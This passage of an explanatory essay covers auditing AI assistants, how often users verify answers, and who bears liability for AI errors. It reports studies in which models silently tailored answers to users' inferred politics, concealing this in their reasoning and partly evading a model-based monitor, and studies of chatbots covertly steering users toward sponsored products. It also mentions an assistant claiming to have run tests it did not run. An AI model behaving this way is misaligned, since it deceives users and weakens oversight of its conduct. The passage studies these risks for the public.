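The trials also have to be independent. Asking 194 times in one chat won't work, because earlier answers can influence later ones, and a memory feature can cause the same problem across chats. Comparing two groups takes even more trials. If an assistant advises 60% of men and 50% of women to ask for a higher salary, a researcher needs about 388 answers for each group to detect the difference just as reliably.

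Even a clear result may have an innocent explanation. Brand A may be cheaper or more durable, in which case recommending it 60% of the time could be too little. The count shows only that the assistant favors the brand, and someone has to compare the shoes to find out whether it should.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

An assistant can also give different answers to people with different views. A liberal and a conservative can each receive a reasonable-sounding answer without seeing the other's. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that answers can be politically slanted through selective facts and built-in assumptions that users may not notice.

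In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) audited 15 downloadable models for this. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave the model a clue about the user's politics, either in the user's message or in material a tool had supposedly retrieved, such as emails, notes or browsing history. In other scenarios, the clue was about the user's ethical outlook or expertise. The researchers compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the clue.

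The analysis covered cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. When the model was given the clue, 43% to 58% of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the clue was delivered. Each question had two sides, so a model that picked one at random would match the user about half the time. The figures therefore don't measure how often the clue changed the answer. In many cases the models' reasoning included an explicit statement that the answer should suit the user, which is better evidence of tailoring.

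But all 15 models were less likely to state in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer when the clue came from retrieved material than when it was in the user's message. Among answers that followed the preference, the difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. An assistant with access to someone's email may therefore pick up their politics there and adjust its answer without saying so. Telling models to explain how each source shaped their answer narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In several of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about clues in the user's message.

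Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to spot tailored answers from the full transcript, including the clue and the reasoning. Given one tailored answer and one other answer, it would have rated the tailored one as more suspicious only about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who sees only the reply has less evidence. They can open a new chat with no memory of them, state the opposite view, and ask again. A complete reversal would be worth noticing, but one pair of answers isn't enough to distinguish a small slant from ordinary variation.

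### Hidden advertising

Advertising gives companies a reason to create such patterns deliberately. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that major companies were experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations by April 2026, after earlier describing advertising in chats as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". The paper also cites estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products.

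An advertisement in a box next to the answer is fairly easy to recognise. Salvi and colleagues studied promotion that is part of the advice itself. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue, which they could keep or exchange for $1. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted.

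| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

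The detection score is the share of books a participant named as sponsored that really were, or zero if they noticed nothing. Sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better than the others on average, and about 20% of people would have chosen one without any promotion. In the first column, persuasion roughly tripled that share, and even covert persuasion doubled it.

Most people missed the promotion. Only 14.6% of those who used the covert chatbot reported any bias, compared with 22.3% of those whose chatbot had no instruction to hide the promotion. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted. Labels and a warning improved detection but did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels didn't necessarily fail, since a person can know a book is sponsored and still want to read it.

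The harm in this experiment was probably small. People who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their book instead of taking the dollar about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each persuasion group. The same technique could cost people much more if it were used to sell mortgages. The experiment shows what a model can do with such instructions, but it does not show that any commercial assistant has them.

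No participant could have discovered the pattern alone, because each chose only one book. An outsider who knew which books were sponsored would have needed to see about 34 people's choices to tell the covert chatbot's 40.7% rate of sponsored choices from 20%. An outsider who didn't know which books were sponsored could have learned only which books were popular, even from more choices.

### Covert political persuasion

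Hidden persuasion was much weaker in an eight-week political experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group's chatbot argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

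The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The size of the shift doesn't show whether people noticed the covert arguments, because someone can notice an argument and still be persuaded, or miss it and keep their view.

The difference from the book experiment may arise partly because the book chatbot had more opportunity to influence people. Everyone who talked to it had come for a recommendation, and probably few had strong feelings about which novel to read. People may go weeks without raising economic policy with a chatbot, and they already have opinions on the subject. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot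 can't force anyone to have such a conversation.

No user could see a shift of 1 percentage point in people's answers to a yes-or-no question. Detecting it would take about 39,000 people in each of two groups, or fewer if researchers know people's earlier views. Across 50 million users, the same shift would change half a million answers.

Differences between assistants are easier to measure because they can be larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) pooled results from 19,145 people and seven models. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Someone who had talked to only one of the models could not have known where it ranked.

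### Who can see the pattern

Outside researchers can send an assistant thousands of matched requests and compare the replies. They can find a 60% preference for one shoe brand this way, but they can't explain it. They may also miss patterns that appear only in the consumer product, where the assistant has a memory of each user and perhaps instructions from advertisers. Conversations donated by users can fill part of this gap, but the donors may not be typical users.

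The developer can see far more than a user can. It can read the hidden instructions, search the logs, and rerun the same request with one detail changed. It can also check whether the assistant opened the file it says it read. But a developer that earns money from brand A has little reason to look for a bias towards it, and even less to publish evidence of one. An independent auditor doesn't have that conflict of interest but needs the same access. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing such systems is difficult without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

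An auditor who finds no payment and no instruction to promote brand A still has to count how often the model recommends it. The model can pick up a preference for brand A from its training data because more people have written about that brand.

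## How often users check, and what warnings change

Almost anyone can check a fact such as a museum's opening hours, though no single user can find a bias that appears only across thousands of conversations. It is hard to establish how often people check the things they can, because most of the evidence is self-reported.

### What people say they do

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 people in the US and UK, most of whom used chatbots. Of the users, 89.5% said they were mainly responsible for checking the answers themselves, but 35.5% said they rarely or never did. F-Secure sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise risky habits. It also applies the 35.5% figure to answers in general in one place and only to answers that "sound confident" in another.

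In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked a representative sample of 1,503 US adults whether, why and how they checked AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, sorted the 890 usable free-text answers. Google makes an AI assistant, so it may prefer to find that users are careful. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) is by academics with no product to sell, but its 192 participants, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, were recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email.

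| Survey | Always or regularly check | Check sometimes, or just said "yes" | Rarely or never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 29.9% | 34.6% | 35.5% |
| Kelley and colleagues | 13% | 62% | 24% |
| Ryser and colleagues | 38% | 51% | 11% |

The share of people who rarely or never check AI outputs is three times as high in the first survey as in the last. Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions and samples. People who volunteer for a university survey about AI errors probably care about those errors more than most people do. That survey also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which some said had shaken their trust.

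People mean different things by checking. Some who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified AI output also said they accepted its summaries without question. In the American survey, only 25% mentioned comparing an answer with another source. Among F-Secure's respondents who checked, one in five asked the same chatbot again, which adds little evidence.

### What prompts a check

*Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, describes interviews in which people in the US and India shared their screens while using chatbots. They tended to check an answer if it contradicted what they already thought or if a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, people looking into their legal rights confirmed the answer on government or law firm websites.

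People who check only surprising answers mainly catch errors that conflict with what they already know. One interviewee noticed that a chatbot had given last year's college football schedule, but someone who didn't follow football would have had no reason to check it. The stakes are a better guide to when to check, because people usually know how serious a mistake would be before they read the answer.

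Many interviewees also took the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate, and didn't click on them. One saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 27 countries and territories, only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Fewer people use chatbots than search engines for news, so the gap among users must be smaller. Of the chatbot users who did click, 44% wanted to verify a fact.

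F-Secure asked what stopped people from checking. The most common reasons were that they had no reliable source to check against (37.5%) and that the answer already seemed good enough (34.4%). Fewer said that checking took too long (19.2%) or that they didn't know how (15.4%). In a separate question, 47.3% agreed that they don't question an answer further if it sounds right.

### Half the answers wrong, and a search button

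Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did instead of asking them. In their experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. For every participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong, in random order. Participants earned 10 pence for each question they got right, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

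Most people visited a website other than an AI tool either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). The other 54 did so for some questions. People were no more likely to visit such a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

The strongest predictor was how much people trusted chatbots in general. People with more trust were more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message and less likely to look anywhere else. The researchers measured trust after the quiz, so part of this link may exist because finding errors lowered people's trust. People who knew more about how chatbots work didn't check more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

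Web search brought no gain in the quiz described earlier, partly because of how the researchers built it. For each question, they gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and many pages wrongly call it the first. Someone who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could easily land on a page that confirmed it. Searching probably works better on more ordinary questions, as it did in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

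People who consulted other AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, were more accurate, but this was clear only when the experiment's chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the link was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.329). A second AI may therefore have mostly reassured people about answers that were already correct. People also did no better on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did. This suggests that people who consult several AIs were more accurate for other reasons, so the result is a poor basis for advising everyone to consult more of them.

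### The effect of a friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to a warm version of the chatbot. It gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis, and closed by offering to explore the topic further.

A warm tone didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that a given person would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large, but it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The tone probably made people more inclined to agree whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

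Accuracy didn't fall significantly with the warm chatbot, which seems odd if people were accepting more of its mistakes. One likely reason is that each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the two other wrong ones.

The researchers think that warmth sways people's decisions when sources conflict and they have to choose. Only seven participants mentioned the tone when asked how they had decided, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Other research suggests that politeness has a different effect. Blanchard and colleagues' review includes a study titled *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*.

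The participants may not have been typical, because most people who started the study left when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed had agreed to let researchers watch their browsing, and may have checked more carefully than they would at home.

### Copying, pasting and finished work

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's replies. People who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. People who accepted many errors copied whole paragraphs and kept returning to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it,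 and then accepted it.

People may also be less critical of output that looks finished. Anthropic (2026) used an AI model to look for 11 signs of skilled use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. In these, users gave more direction but questioned the result less.

| What users did | Difference when the conversation produced an artifact |
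|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Noticed missing context | −5.2 |

Anthropic suggests that a polished result may look as if it needs no further questions. It adds that users may have tested the output outside the chat, for example by running the program or showing a draft to a colleague, and the data don't include those checks. Outside testing is a more convincing explanation for programs than for documents, because running an app tests it, while looking at a report's layout doesn't show whether its figures are right. Anthropic's comparison groups programs and documents together, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from each.

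### Do disclaimers make people check?

The usual response to this is a disclaimer in small print below the chat box. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) tested whether such disclaimers make people want to verify an answer. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of something at once and compare people's choices between versions to estimate how much each feature matters. This lets them separate the effect of a disclaimer from the effect of a cited source, even when both appear in the same answer.

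In one study, 1,417 participants in Germany chose which AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections they would verify. The answers differed in their disclaimer, their cited sources, whether the content was true, and their topic, giving 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations.

Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to pick an answer to verify. Highly credible sources made them less likely to, whether or not they trusted those sources. An answer's content had more influence, and people tended to pick answers they already doubted.

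Participants in the experiment only stated their choices and didn't have to carry out the check, so the results probably overstate how diligent people are. This also makes the result for disclaimers more discouraging, since a notice that has no effect when checking takes no effort seems unlikely to work when it takes five minutes. The finding on credible sources is harder to judge, because checking less is sensible if the source supports the answer, but people can't know that without opening it.

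*Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how disclaimers affect people's impressions of scientific texts written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Longer notices about the AI's strengths made the text seem more credible, and so did notices about its limitations, perhaps because readers took the frankness as a sign of honesty. The experiments measured what people thought of the texts, so they don't show whether anyone checked less. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that disclaimers create overconfidence, but its evidence is self-reported ratings from 52 mostly young, highly educated people.

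Studies of behaviour are scarcer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned some medical students to see the standard ChatGPT warning. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, the warning made no difference to how far the students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. The review also describes an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

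In one experiment in the review, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and on estimating quantities from pictures. A permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, as did highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high. But neither generally made people better at telling good advice from bad.

A disclaimer of that kind can do more harm than good. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and the disclaimer makes users reject an extra 10% of all its answers, whether right or wrong. They then reject nine more right answers for every extra wrong one. This does little harm if they look the answer up afterward, but it could do serious harm if they ignore good medical advice.

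People don't much like general warnings either. Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to mark phrases in sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. Positive marks outnumbered negative ones by only 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes", compared with 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", though several people wanted to know how to verify them. Liking a phrase doesn't show that someone will act on it. But 70% of respondents already thought that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so most of them would learn little from another reminder.

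### Warnings, pauses and training

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect its errors in three kinds of task. A user who is warned that an assistant often gives last year's opening hours knows which line of the answer to check, unlike a user who only reads "AI can make mistakes". But somebody has to find out where the system fails, and update the description when the company replaces the model.

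Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and doctors and pilots have long used similar methods, such as checklists. In one common version, people must commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that such methods reduce automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

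Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a plan and a draft, for example for a report on a set of product reviews. Before people could accept the draft, some had to answer short questions about the plan:

- One group identified assumptions behind it. A plan to count complaints, say, might assume that every review is about the same version of the product.
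- Another considered how the result would change if the AI altered a key step.
- A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel more demanding. Doing both exercises may have been no better than doing one, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor basis for choosing a safeguard.

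The study gives some reason to think that a well-chosen question works better than a general warning. It doesn't show that people would keep thinking about the question after seeing it a hundred times. Earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, discussed by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the most effective interruptions were often the most annoying to users. Companies compete for users, so they have little incentive to add such interruptions. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, note that forced pauses can also make people reject good answers.

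Training has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The advice was sound for one group and contained serious errors, inserted by the researchers, for the other. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently didn't fully protect them, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

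### Is it careless not to check?

Checking 20 AI answers a day for five minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes. Few people who use AI to save time will do that. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Others said they used AI mainly for entertainment or for tasks where a mistake wouldn't matter. By the cost-benefit rule introduced earlier, these are good reasons not to check.

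People who never opened a website in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues had a reason not to check. The chatbot was already right half the time, so checking every question perfectly would have earned them an extra 5 pence per question on average, which pays for 14 seconds of work at the study's hourly rate of £12.50. The 136 people who did visit websites presumably wanted to get the answers right for their own sake. Treating every question alike was also reasonable, since each was worth the same amount and people had little sign of which answers were wrong. Those who always checked and those who never did differed mostly in how far they trusted chatbots, and whether it was reasonable not to check depends on whether that trust was justified.

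Many people base their trust on experience. Some respondents in the American survey said they had checked at first and stopped after the answers kept turning out right. This is a sensible way to learn, but it takes more checks than people might expect. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a user's first 20 checks have a 36% chance of finding no errors.

Published accuracy figures can mislead people too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers tested them alone. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual resources. The models are old, but better ones would still depend on what the user tells them. Someone who skips a check because the assistant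 scores 95% on a test may be relying on a figure that doesn't apply to them.

Carrying trust over from one kind of question to another is the hardest habit to defend, because a chatbot's good record with recipes is little guide to whether it's right about two medicines being safe to take together. F-Secure found that 41.4% of people who used chatbots for many kinds of tasks rarely or never checked the answers, compared with 25.8% of those who kept to certain tasks or simple ones. The survey can't show which came first, since people who don't check may be more willing to use AI for everything. A third of users asked for personal advice on health, money or relationships.

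## Is telling users to verify oversight or a transfer of liability?

People who ask a chatbot about their health or money have usually accepted terms that make them responsible for checking its answers. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, require users to evaluate output "for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before they use or share it. Users also agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, and to use it at their "sole risk". The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

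For a subscriber paying $20 a month, that limit is $240. If a wrong answer about a court deadline cost the subscriber $5,000, they would bear at least $4,760 of the loss. The limit applies only as far as the law allows, and people in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are no more lenient toward companies, which are "solely responsible" for evaluating what the system produces.

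Other providers use similar language. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on Claude's output without independently confirming it. Microsoft's October 2025 terms described its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only", according to TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs*. Few people read terms of use, but most will have seen the short disclaimer near the chat box. In 2025, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google asked users to double-check responses from Claude and Gemini, but none of these notices explained how.

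Oversight means checking by someone who can see the evidence, judge it and change what happens. A transfer of liability makes the user bear the loss from an error by the provider's system. Telling users to verify an output can be both. Someone told to check a museum's opening hours can easily do so, and bears the loss if they don't and the trip is wasted. The more serious charge is that for some outputs the instruction moves the loss to users without adding any oversight.

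### The charge, step by step

1. Overseeing an answer takes access to the evidence, the ability to judge it, enough time, and the power to change the outcome.
2. For several classes of output, users lack at least one of these.
3. The provider could often make the check more cheaply.
4. The terms leave the loss with the user.
5. For those outputs, telling users to verify therefore moves liability to them without adding oversight.

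The first premise is hard to dispute, because a check that lacks any of the four cannot prevent a mistake. Users nearly always have the power to change the outcome, since they can ignore advice they don't trust. They can lose that power when an assistant acts for them, for example by buying a train ticket before they have seen the date on it. Users more often lack access, as with a claim that the provider has deleted their chat, or ability, as with reading an X-ray.

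The third premise depends on how many people need the same check. Suppose 10,000 people ask whether a visa application needs a certain form. If each takes three minutes to look it up, they spend 500 hours in total, while an expert employed by the provider could settle the question in an hour. The provider can also automate some checks. Oumi's software, for example, compared thousands of search answers with the pages they cited.

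The fourth premise has a gap, because saying that the terms *move* a loss suggests that the provider would otherwise have paid it. In many legal systems, someone who gives careless information is liable for a purely financial loss only if they owed the other person a duty of care, and a court may find that a free chatbot's provider owed none. The terms would then confirm that the user already bore the loss, and deleting the disclaimer would not by itself compensate anybody. The terms would still count as a transfer of liability in the sense used here, because the user pays for the provider's error.

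### Overseers who cannot oversee

Governments tried a similar arrangement before chatbots became popular. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee algorithms used in public decisions, such as risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that putting a person nominally in charge can give agencies a false sense of security when they adopt faulty algorithms, and can let agencies and vendors escape accountability for the harm.

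Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Under the same rule, the provider of an AI assistant could count user checking as a safeguard only after testing whether users can and do check its outputs.

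The comparison is limited because officials use a court's risk score to decide about a defendant, who can't opt out, whereas most chatbot users choose to ask, can stop at any time and are deciding for themselves. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly where users have little choice, for example when a company replaces its telephone helpline with a chatbot.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about accidents in which people blamed a human operator who nominally oversaw an automated system but had only limited control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

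One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators had checked the instrument they were given, but it couldn't show them whether the valve was closed. A user who asks an assistant whether it really ran the tests, and reads "yes", is in much the same position.

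Some users who are blamed for AI errors are not crumple zones, because they could have checked the output. The lawyers who cited invented court cases in their filings had the training to check them, a professional duty to do so, and free tools that could check each case in a minute. A patient who believed an AI's confident misreading of their own X-ray had none of these.

### What can be said for the instruction

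The best argument for telling users to verify is that they know things the provider does not. Suppose a nursing student and a man with kidney disease ask, in the same words, whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. Only the man knows that his question is urgent and that his kidneys matter to the answer. The provider's checks can't account for a condition he hasn't mentioned.

This is a good reason to involve users, but not to tell them to verify the answer. The man knows enough to see that the answer is worth checking, but not enough to judge whether it is right. An assistant that asked "Do you have any kidney problems?" would use what he knows without requiring him to judge the pharmacology.

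Disclaimers have some value even if few people act on them. A new user may not know that fluent answers can be false, and someone deciding whether to rely on an assistant for their taxes is better off knowing this. A disclaimer takes almost no effort to include, so it would be odd to remove it just because most people ignore it.

But a notice that appears under every answer is as likely to appear under a right answer as a wrong one, so by the rule for expert testimony described earlier, it is no evidence about whether a particular answer is right. At best it lowers trust in all answers, and experiments have found little sign that it makes people check them. The defence justifies keeping the notice as information, but not using it to decide who is liable.

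A third defence rests on an economic principle that Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Sometimes that is the user. If an assistant drafts a letter to a landlord and gets the flat number wrong, the tenant can see the mistake at a glance, while the provider would have to find out where the tenant lives. Making the provider pay for such errors would be wasteful.

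Under the same principle, the provider should bear the loss when it holds the evidence or can do one check that serves thousands of people. The principle therefore can't justify a single clause that leaves nearly every loss with the user, regardless of the kind of error.

### Would liability make assistants refuse?

The most practical worry is that a provider facing large claims would stop answering useful questions. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about household repairs. It gets 99 right, each worth $5 to the person who asked, and one wrong, which causes $200 of damage. Users gain $495 and lose $200, so they are $295 better off.

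Now suppose the provider earns two cents an answer, or $2 in total. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $200 whether or not it had been careless. It would do better to refuse all 100 questions, although answering them does more good than harm, since users receive most of the benefit while the provider would bear all of the loss. The provider could charge an extra $2 per answer, which users who gain $5 should be willing to pay, but that would end free access for many people.

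This objection is much weaker under a negligence rule, which makes the provider pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an automatic check costs one cent per answer and catches 80% of errors in time to correct them. Ignoring false alarms, the provider spends $1 to prevent an expected loss of $160. If it skips the check, a court could reasonably find it careless and make it pay. If it runs the check, it owes nothing for the errors that get through and keeps half of its $2, so it has no reason to refuse the questions.

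Users would bear the remaining expected loss of $40. The rule also requires courts to decide which checks are reasonable, which is expensive and uncertain in a field that changes every few months. A cautious company might still refuse to answer some questions to avoid that dispute. The objection is therefore a reason to limit what providers pay, but not to reduce it to almost nothing.

### Applying the test to each class

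| Class | What the user tends to lack | Who can usually check most cheaply | Does "please verify" add oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly testable results | Little, if the result is visible | The user | Yes |
| Facts with a source | Sometimes access or time | The user for a single fact, the provider for whether its links support the answer | Often |
| Summaries and translations | Time for a long source, or ability to read the language | The provider for added claims, a bilingual person for an important translation | Sometimes |
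| Expert advice and predictions | Ability | A professional, or the provider testing many cases | Only if the user can reach a professional in time |
| Self-reports | Access | The provider, from its logs | Rarely |
| Aggregate properties | Access to other people's answers | The provider or an auditor | No |

Telling users to verify an output is oversight when they can check it themselves. Someone who can try a formula on a column with a known total, for example, has everything oversight requires, so telling them to do so is good advice. For aggregate properties and most self-reports, the instruction transfers liability, because even a diligent user has nothing to examine.

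In the classes in between, who can catch an error depends on what the error is. A user can look up a museum's closing day. If an answer's own links don't support it, the provider could have found that out before showing the answer. Summaries are harder for both users and providers to check, because the automatic checks described earlier found additions far more reliably than omissions. A provider that checked a lease summary for invented clauses would still have to leave some of the search for missing ones to the tenant.

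The instruction to verify is most awkward for expert advice. Telling a patient to verify a diagnosis amounts to telling them to see a doctor. That may be sound advice, but some people ask an assistant because they can't afford a doctor or can't get an appointment soon, so they can't follow it. Patients who try to judge the answers on their own may reject more right ones than wrong ones.

### The customer who did not click

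Courts have had to rule on companies' argument that people could have checked what they were told. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount after travelling. Deeth Williams Wall's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* explains that the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted it.

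Air Canada refused the discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link (Mondaq, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, which required "reasonable care to ensure their representations are accurate and not misleading" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

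Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Other sums brought the total to C$812.02. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal also thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to double-check one part of a website against another.

By the four conditions, Moffatt could have checked the answer. The page was one click away and in plain English, and he had not yet paid. The tribunal still protected him, so its reasoning goes further than the charge against disclaimers. The explanation is that Air Canada itself was answering. The airline sets its own fares, and a customer who finds two conflicting statements from it has no obvious reason to prefer one of them. If ChatGPT had described the policy instead, the airline's website would have been the better source, and there would have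 been a stronger case for expecting him to check it.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also concerned a company that provided a chatbot to its own customers, and the tribunal didn't decide what the developer of a general assistant owes to the public.

### The journalist who did not believe it

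Warnings to users helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

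The court gave three reasons, any of which would have been enough:

- **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts. He knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated disclaimers. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information.
- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
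- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl determined within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He had access to other evidence, the experience to judge it, time, and control over whether to publish. If every reader had these advantages, telling readers to verify would be reasonable oversight.

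The disclaimers helped OpenAI both by affecting what a reasonable reader would understand and because the court treated them as part of the company's effort to avoid harm. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little left to litigate. But he thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also questions judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company that large more or less sets the practice.

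Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took". This is the legal version of the refusal objection, and it still allows a future claimant to identify a specific check that a careful developer would have made.

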